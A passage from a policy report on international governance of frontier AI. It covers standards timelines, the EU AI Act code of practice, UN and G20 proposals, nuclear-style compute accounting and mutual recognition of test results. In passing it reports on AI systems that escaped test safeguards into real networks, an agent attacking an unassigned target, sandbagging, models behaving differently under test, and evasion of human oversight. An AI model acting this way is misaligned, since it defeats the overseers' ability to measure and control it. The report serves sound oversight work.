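| Committee draft | Committee members comment or vote, sometimes over several rounds; the committee can skip this stage | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry draft | All ISO members vote and comment | 8 weeks for translation, then 12 for the vote |
| Final draft | A last vote, if the committee wants one | 8 weeks |

Under ISO's rules, an enquiry draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If the only voters were 40 participating members, 11 negative votes would defeat a draft that the other 29 supported. Neither China nor the United States can therefore pass or block a draft alone.

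The whole process takes up to 36 months by default. A finished text can go straight to the enquiry vote, but translation, voting and about 16 weeks of preparation for publication still take 36 weeks in total. New proposals still normally follow the longer tracks of 24 or 36 months, according to a list that ISO (2026) compiled in July.

Frontier models change much faster than formal standards. Anthropic, for example, went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 between April and September 2026. That April, Singapore proposed a standard on benchmarking generative AI and on red teaming (organised attempts to make a system misbehave). InDiplomacy reports that experts from more than 35 countries, including the United States and China, were due to discuss it in Singapore that month. On a 36-month track, the standard would appear in 2029. If developers release a new generation of models every six months,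 six will have come out by then. ISO normally reviews a published standard only every five years.

Despite that delay, definitions, rules for handling sampling error and a list of what every report must disclose should still be useful in 2029, but a particular set of hacking tasks probably won't be. ISO can already update details without a new vote on the whole standard. For example, a maintenance agency updates ISO's list of two-letter country codes whenever a country changes its name. SC 42 could let a similar agency update a list of approved tests, although governments would then care a great deal about who ran the agency.

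### The American project on frontier risk

In June 2026 the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an American body accredited by ANSI, invited people to help write a standard specifically for frontier AI. The standard is titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI" (ANSI, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). The project, INCITS 594, covers every stage of risk management for dangers such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. It concerns how a company manages these risks, so it may not produce a test that two laboratories could run in the same way.

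INCITS invited industry, government, academia and civil society, but the people publicly associated with the work so far come largely from industry. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project in the announcement and moderated a panel about it in Denver on 29 July, with speakers from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. The agenda, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes the framework as drawing on the risk processes that leading developers have published. INCITS's *AI* page lists officers from Google, Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture. The standard could therefore end up mostly describing what developers already do. ANSI's rules offer some protection against this by requiring an open process in which no single interest dominates.

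According to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), the panel discussed how to write a standard general enough to last and how to certify systems that keep changing after assessment. A standard that requires only "adequate" elicitation will outlast several generations of models, but it will not specify how many attempts to make. INCITS does not appear to have published a draft since the panel.

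The INCITS group on AI also prepares the American position in SC 42, and a national body can submit a finished standard directly to the enquiry vote. If enough other countries supported it, the project's standard could then become an international one in less than a year.

### What frameworks and ISO standards can learn from each other

The INCITS project has to combine AI developers' safety frameworks with general risk management standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards such as ISO 31000, on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

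| Part of the process | Developers' safety frameworks | ISO and IEC standards |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | A list of dangers chosen in advance | A procedure meant to find unexpected dangers too |
| Setting limits | Capability thresholds tied to particular safeguards | Criteria based on likelihood and severity, with reasons |
| Analysis | Detailed model tests, with early signs that trigger deeper ones | Several methods used together, but little on testing AI models |
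| Outsiders | Third-party tests, in some frameworks | Rarely any |
| Responsibility | Named officers or groups, often without a promise of resources | Top managers, with separate oversight and enough resources |
| Safeguards | Measures made for AI, such as misuse filters and staged release | A check on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

The most important gap in the frameworks is that they rarely translate test results into risk. A framework can require a developer to add safeguards when a model succeeds in 57% of simulated attacks, without estimating how many real attacks would result or how much harm they would do. ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Aviation standards go further and set a numerical limit. Catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of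 continuous flying.

Nobody can yet set a comparable number for AI, because there have been too few incidents. The Denver panel considered how capability thresholds and threat modelling (working out how an attacker would use a model) could substitute for the missing data. A standard could address part of the Oxford criticism by requiring developers to publish their estimates of likelihood and severity, with the uncertainty, so that readers could see when a threshold was based on little more than a guess.

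ISO designed its AI standards for systems with a known purpose, such as a tool that screens loan applications. So a company can follow ISO/IEC 23894 carefully without learning how to test whether a model will hack a corporate network.

The memo covers only five frameworks, and Anthropic has since replaced its own. Ziosi and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may do things internally that their frameworks leave out. But those omissions matter more once laws refer to the frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that new legislation increasingly builds the frameworks into reporting requirements.

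### From the AI Act to the code of practice

A voluntary text gains legal force when a legislature imposes a general duty and accepts compliance with the text as a way to fulfil it. The European Union has taken this approach furthest for frontier models.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate their models, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but no agreed protocol exists for evaluating loss of control.

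The code of practice fills the gap for now. Independent experts wrote it in a process with nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, accepts adherence to the code as a way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties, and should expect more questions. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

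The code's safety and security chapter requires more of evaluations than most developers' frameworks do. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Evaluators must work at least as hard as realistic attackers would to elicit a model's capabilities, and they must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The law firm BCLP notes that providers must consider a model's propensities, such as lawlessness, as well as abilities such as evading human oversight.

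Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. They send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it.

Commitment 8 of the code addresses a criticism in the Oxford memo. It requires each company to assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and independently checking that the system works. The company must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) adds a detailed checklist for overseeing risk.

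Under the European Union's code of practice, each company sets its own levels of acceptable risk. The code doesn't fix the number of attempts or the computing budget for evaluations, or the score that counts as dangerous.

Signatories of the code include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 in spring 2026. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which matters most for frontier risk. The Act binds all these companies whether or not they sign the code.

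### Enforcement so far

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

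The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to an undisclosed number of developers and covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright. By October the Commission was reviewing replies, some from Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

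A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law, and the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers by early December 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing.

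The EU AI Office probably has too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising AI models by 2030. If the office cannot repeat developers' tests, it has to rely on what developers and their chosen evaluators report.

### Harmonised standards and the developers' alternative

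The Act treats the code as a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission requests such a standard from one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI). Once the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must assume that a company following it meets the duties the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The code does not offer this "presumption of conformity". In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body writes it and companies remain free to comply in another way.

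The European bodies can adopt an ISO or IEC text, so an SC 42 standard could acquire legal force in Europe if it satisfied the Commission's request. An ISO standard on how a company manages risk might not satisfy it, because Article 55 is about dangers to the public.

No harmonised standard appears to cover Article 55 yet, and delays to other standards under the Act suggest a long wait. The standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were so late that the EU postponed the rules for those systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028. The EU did not postpone the duties for frontier models, which now apply.

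Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reported on 2 September that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing for industry-led safety standards with government oversight. The companies said that quickly evolving practices could address cyber risks and prevent a "race to the bottom". Both had signed the code of practice, and the AI Office had sent its first requests days earlier.

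The developers are right about speed, since a working group of companies can change a test in weeks. But their rules could not replace the Act. Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can write harmonised standards, so neither Appia's criteria nor a test from the planned Standards Authority could by itself give a company the presumption of conformity. The Commission could still include industry rules in a revised code or accept them as evidence of the state of the art. It would then need its own experts to judge whether the industry's tests were strict enough, and Pour Demain found a lack of such staff.

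### Trade rules and international standards

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives international standards some legal weight. Under its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard as a basis, if one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. The EU lost a case on this rule in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species, although an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species, including one from Peru, if they added a word such as the country of origin.

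If SC 42 published a standard for testing cyber abilities and the EU then required a quite different test, the United States could complain that the EU should have started from SC 42's text. The EU could reply, often correctly, that a test designed three years earlier no longer measures what current models can do.

It is doubtful whether the agreement covers AI models, because it applies to goods. A robot with a model inside is plainly a good, but a model that customers use through a website looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services gives international standards much less weight. Model weights that people download fit neither category well, and WTO members have never settled how to classify digital products sent online. The EU notified its draft AI Act under the goods agreement in 2021, which suggests it thought at least part of the Act was covered. But that draft had no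 rules for general-purpose models.

Even a government that won such a case might gain little. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

The trade rule also favours some standards bodies over others. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's appeals body decided that a standard counts as international only if the organisation behind it is open to every WTO member. ISO and IEC should pass that test, but the ten-member network of national institutes and an authority founded by three American companies probably would not.

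### Why Washington supports this kind of standard

The US government openly promotes standards as a source of national advantage. Craig Schlenoff, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, told the ANSI summit in July that one of the agency's aims was "Positioning the U.S. to dominate in the AI technical standards arena" (Schlenoff (2026), in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST’s AI Initiatives*). This interest has outlasted a change of president. NIST wrote a plan for global engagement on AI standards in 2024, under President Biden, and Schlenoff still listed it among NIST's projects.

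NIST helps private bodies write standards instead of imposing its own. In a pilot project, it publishes "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can take over and finish. Neither its zero draft on testing nor its newer draft on evaluation would make two developers' results comparable. NIST designed the first as a general framework that leaves out specific methods. The second, open for comment until October, helps organisations build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

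The AI agent initiative that Kratsios announced in New Delhi takes the same approach, and its stated aims include American leadership in international standards bodies. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes a panel at that summit where officials discussed standards with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

The US government can support SC 42's work and still refuse a global regime, because the committee has no authority over governments and many of its experts come from industry.

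The aim of dominance is harder to reconcile with how the committee works. The United States has one vote, and other countries may vote against a text that Washington has promoted as a tool of American power. Washington also cannot ensure that a voluntary standard stays voluntary abroad. If the EU adopted an SC 42 text as a harmonised standard, American developers, who already have to comply with Article 55 in Europe, would have a strong reason to follow it there.

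## Proposals for a UN institution and a G20 agreement

Only governments can require every developer to take the tests that a standards body publishes. In autumn 2026, Norway and Finland proposed that UN members consider creating an international institution for frontier AI. Britain proposed that autumn that the G20 (19 countries, the European Union and the African Union) agree on principles for keeping AI under human control.

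### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their appeal in New York on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met on AI. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on a page. After citing recent cases in which AI systems got past test safeguards and entered real computer systems, the signatories make three requests:

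- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

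The signatories address their request for mandatory testing to companies, which weakens it, because a company that promises to test its own models cannot bind a competitor that refuses. Like the US reviews before release, the mandatory testing would also miss accidents that happen during internal testing.

The wording on the institution is vague. To "enable" verification could mean publishing methods or sending inspectors. Convening states would let them meet but would not give them the power to halt a model. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and specifies no thresholds.

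Governments would also have to decide what counts as crossing a threshold. In August OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. States could have met while the tests were still running if unresolved doubt was enough to count, but they would have had no reason to meet if the rules required a confirmed result.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the others came from 20 countries:

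- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain.
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) was on the launch list, and none appears to have joined since. The signatories do include half of the ten members of the national institutes' testing network.

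Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and the safeguards therefore need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Yoshua Bengio made much the same argument to the Security Council. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the leaders have chosen the wrong remedy. He argues that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the US government could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

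Spielkamp is right about the delay, and the EU's powers over frontier models have been in force since August. Hacking laws are a less certain tool because they generally require intent, which is hard to prove against an executive when an AI agent attacked a target nobody had assigned it. Governments can also negotiate while they enforce existing law.

### The Paris Call

France produced its own text on 9 November, after President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting with governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first governments to sign. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI are not listed.

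The Paris Call is more specific about testing. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test protocols and results. They also want the network of national institutes to help make results comparable. Companies would follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so authority would stay with each country.

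The two official English versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on one point. The Élysée's version includes verification in a list of urgent priorities, and the Canadian version leaves it out. This may only be an editing difference, since the Canadian text still requires independent third-party evaluation.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement contained no timetable or penalties. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

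### What the UN already has

The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research in an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others compare experience, and its co-chairs write a summary. The first meeting was in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027.

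Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has regulatory power. The panel cannot require a developer to hand over a model or its test logs, and the Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. The Assembly also limited both to non-military matters. The United States still voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

The panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control in September. UN Secretary-General António Guterres then encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier developers and national institutes, to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel needs their help because the developers often hold the most recent evidence about dangerous abilities.

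Guterres endorsed the idea of a new institution. In November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown, he went further and asked member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to push for the framework.

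### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) quotes his aim of agreeing on a single set of global principles and standards. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four "guardrails":

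1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Disclosure and independent checks are the easiest of these to turn into duties, because anyone can see whether a company has filed a report or admitted an evaluator. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, as Dario Amodei has also proposed. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that one evaluator published, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. A compact would therefore need to specify who may redact a report and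 on what grounds.

Human control is much harder to promise. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter to Burnham in which UK AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that it saw no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. No test can yet establish that AI will always do what people want. G20 members could more credibly promise to stop a model's development when its developers cannot show that they control it.

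The fourth guardrail could divide the group. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who uses them. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and France's Mistral also publishes open-weight models.

IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027. Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait until then to act. UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami later in December 2026. Trump will hand the G20 presidency to Burnham at that meeting.

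Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could prevent British law from conflicting with the eventual agreement. But Britain would negotiate without binding duties of its own to show other governments, and a law that waited for the summit would be unlikely to take effect before 2028.

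### Four legal routes

The Norwegian-Finnish proposal doesn't specify how states would create the institution. The choice matters because each route gives it different powers:

| Route | Who has to agree | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of the members voting, or two-thirds on important questions | Can set up a UN body, but cannot make states obey it |
| Treaty | Each state that joins | Binds those states, and can give inspectors a right of entry |
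| Security Council decision | Nine of the 15 members, without a veto from any of the five permanent ones | Can bind every UN member |
| G20 leaders' declaration | By custom, all the members | A political promise without legal force |

An institution with inspectors would almost certainly need a treaty. The Manchester Compact will probably be a political declaration, though Britain has not settled this. Few people know what form the compact will take, according to a Politico article relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions called the approach almost a "coalition of the willing". Politico's sources expected Burnham to start private talks in Miami rather than announce anything substantial there.

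A declaration can still have practical effects. When Gordon Brown chaired the G20 in London in April 2009, its leaders turned a loose forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board. The board has no legal power over states, but its members agree on standards for banks and other financial firms, put them into national law and review each other's progress. A similar board for AI could be running within a year or two, while a treaty would need negotiation and then ratification in each country. But in 2009 the United States was helping to lead the effort, and a financial crisis had already hurt most of the members.

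The AI principles that G20 leaders endorsed in Osaka in 2019 are a less encouraging precedent. The United States, under Trump, and China both accepted them. The principles include safety, transparency and accountability, but they did not lead to a common test.

### China's position

China officially supports much of what Norway and Finland are asking for. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backed UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, and called for tests based on levels of risk and for AI to remain under human control. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 added support for the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue, for sharing information about safety threats, and for standards work through bodies such as ISO and IEC.

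Chinese officials do not appear to have explained why China stayed out of the Call, but the same documents suggest some priorities that a safety institution might not serve. China wants developing countries to have more access to AI, favours open-source models, and opposes using technological monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures" to obstruct other countries' development. The last objection fits American controls on chips. China could reasonably fear that an institution with capability thresholds would add a second set of limits while leaving those controls in place.

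China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025. Officials said the organisation would promote cooperation on innovation, help countries that lack AI, and gradually align national rules and technical standards while respecting differences between countries' policies. They did not mention inspecting developers or convening states over a dangerous model, so it would not do the main work that the Call proposes. It could, however, compete with a UN institution for members and for influence over standards.

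### What nuclear inspectors can count

Støre compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Much of the agency's inspection work is accounting. It uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For each plant, inspectors check the operator's records against their own measurements and calculate

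missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and ends with 345 kg, 5 kg is missing. Inspectors would want an explanation, although the amount is less than a significant quantity. They also use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

Even this accounting has limits. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors can also miss what a state doesn't declare. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme until 1991 while the agency inspected its declared sites, and the agency later sought wider access to undeclared ones.

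For AI, the nearest equivalent to nuclear material is the specialised chip. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Suppose that a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would then take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

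or about 2.9 million chip-days. A site with 30,000 such chips would need about 96 days. An inspector who knew how many chips a site had could therefore estimate the most it could have trained since the last visit.

The count would not show whether the chips had been used to train a model. A fixed limit would also go out of date, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given ability requires, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends mainly on physics. If the computing power required fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, far below the original limit.

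Accounting fails completely for a model's weights. A thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so nothing is missing.

A register of chips would therefore be only a start. The institution would also need companies to declare their large training runs and give it access to their models for agreed tests of dangerous abilities. The tests would have to provide a threshold, as the significant quantity does in nuclear safeguards, but national institutes have not yet shown that two laboratories working separately get the same result. Checking the declarations without exposing trade secrets is another technical problem.

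The political difference may be larger still. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states may keep nuclear weapons, and the agency inspects only the civilian sites those states offer. Most of its work is in countries that have given up nuclear weapons. An AI institution would have to begin with the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. If it exempted them, it would have very little to inspect.

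The International Atomic Energy Agency also took a long time to build, even with American leadership. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. States without nuclear weapons came under a general duty to accept inspections of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

### What either plan could do without the United States

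Burnham has tried to keep the Americans involved, and even credited Trump with the word "guardrails" when he spoke to MPs. But according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Trump had posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs both the United States and China on board.

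Willing governments could agree on test methods on their own, run the public repository, train evaluators in countries that have none, and test open-weight models from anywhere. They could also collect incident reports from American companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call although the US government did not. Those commitments would be less dependable if Washington objected, because the Commerce Department showed in June that it can order a developer to cut off every foreign user at once.

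Macron has suggested using market access to put pressure on developers. He told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and that accepting its principles should be a condition for entering markets. Developers would then have a commercial reason to comply, whatever their own governments thought. The idea is realistic because the EU can already restrict sales under the AI Act, but it works only for products that a company wants to sell there. Inspectors would still have no right to enter an American laboratory where a company is training a model or using one internally.

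The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how much an institution can do without full American participation. The United States and China signed the treaty in 1996 but have never ratified it, so it is still not in force. Its organisation nevertheless built a network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI institution could likewise start its technical work before a treaty took effect, but it could detect much less from outside the country concerned, because training runs don't produce seismic waves that can be measured abroad, as nuclear explosions do.

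The G20 can also proceed over American objections. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the summit in Johannesburg, and most of the other members adopted a declaration anyway. Britain could use the same approach in Manchester to get a detailed text on testing and incident reports adopted. That would help the participants compare their results, but it would give them no new rights over American developers.

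The alternative is a text that Trump would sign. He has already accepted outside auditors in the White House Accord and an incident channel with China, so disclosure and independent checks may be achievable if each country enforces them itself. Britain also has expertise to offer, since the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of UK AISI's. If Trump would sign only wording as general as the Osaka principles, though, the compact would change little. A short agreement that each government will require its own developers to report serious incidents would achieve more, because other governments could see whether each one had passed the rule.

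## How one country could accept another's test results

The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact could lead governments to test models in similar ways, but neither would require them to accept each other's results. Unless governments do so, a developer may have to repeat much the same evaluation in every market, and users may have to wait for new models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) reports that companies have sometimes released frontier models late in those markets, or not at all, though repeated testing is only one possible reason.

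A country can accept a foreign test report, which records what happened in a test, or a foreign certificate, which records that a model passed. It can also declare another country's rules equivalent to its own, so that a company following the foreign rules need not also follow the domestic ones. Or the two countries can each adopt the same standard and apply it at home.

| Arrangement | What the testing country must do | What the receiving country must do | Control the receiving country gives up |
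|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a test report | Supervise its evaluators and share full records | Check the report, then make its own decision | The right to insist on a repeat test |
| Accept a certificate | Set a pass mark, and withdraw certificates when problems appear | Trust the other authority's verdict as well as its tests | The decision on each model, unless it keeps a right of review |
| Declare foreign rules equivalent | Keep its rules about as strict, and enforce them | Compare the two sets of rules and watch for changes | Routine supervision of the companies covered, until it withdraws the declaration |
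| Adopt the same standard separately | Apply the standard at home | Write the standard into its own law and test for itself | None over individual models |

The proposals for frontier AI lean towards different arrangements, mostly without naming them. OpenAI's linked institutes would accept each other's evidence in the form of test reports. Hassabis's American body would issue verdicts that other countries might come to rely on, as they would on certificates. Amodei's coalition of democracies with compatible standards would work best with declarations of equivalence. The ISO process and the Manchester Compact would lead at most to the same standard in separate national laws. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects with China would not involve recognising each other's results.

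None of these arrangements needs an international body with authority over states, so the main US objection does not apply to them.

### Test reports: the chemicals precedent

Chemical regulators have the best working system for sharing test reports. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States, have been required to accept each other's safety data on chemicals. The duty applies only if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. Each government inspects the laboratories in its country, and experts from other members review how well it does this. A country that receives the data cannot demand a repeat of the test, but it still decides whether to allow the chemical.

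The same division of work would suit AI. Suppose an American laboratory reports that a model completed 8 of 40 simulated cyberattacks, or 20%. A country that requires extra safeguards at 10% would demand them, and one that requires them at 30% might not, but both could rely on the same report.

But the chemicals system depends on detailed test methods that governments have agreed on. The OECD has about 150 test guidelines for chemicals. For AI, there is no agreed protocol for testing loss of control, and national institutes have not yet shown that two laboratories get the same result when they test for any dangerous ability. Unlike a chemical, an AI model may also differ from one laboratory to another and behave differently when it is being tested.

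### Certificates: how aviation regulators rely on each other

Aviation regulators accept much of each other's judgment as well as each other's data. The authority in the manufacturer's country certifies a new design, and authorities elsewhere validate the certificate instead of repeating the whole process. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) focus their checks on unusual features and on points where their rules differ. The FAA relies on European findings about Airbus planes, so the United States already lets a foreign authority do much of the work behind an important safety decision.

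The Boeing 737 MAX showed how relying on another regulator's certification can go wrong. EASA validated the FAA's certificate in March 2017. One plane crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after faulty sensor data caused software called MCAS to push their noses down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA's certification staff did not fully understand the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

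EASA suspended 737 MAX flights a day before the FAA did, and then took back work it would normally have left to the FAA. It approved Boeing's changes itself, reviewed flight controls beyond MCAS and flew its own tests. The FAA let the plane return to service in November 2020. EASA followed in January 2021 with extra conditions, such as a temporary ban on using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings.

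A government that accepts foreign certificates for AI models would likewise need the right to suspend them and enough experts to do its own reviews. Britain could probably review a frontier model itself, but the EU AI Office may be short of staff, and most governments have no team for this work. Each certificate should also apply to one exact version of a model and its surrounding software, because a late change can invalidate an earlier assessment, as happened with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

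Recognition would be harder for AI than for aviation. American and European rules for airliners were already very similar when the two authorities agreed to rely on each other, and both contain a pass mark. Both sides also build large airliners, so each wants the other to accept its certificates. Most frontier developers are American, so other countries would mostly be accepting US certificates, with little to offer in return. Suspending a certificate also does little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

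### Shared standards: what the Basel Committee can and cannot do

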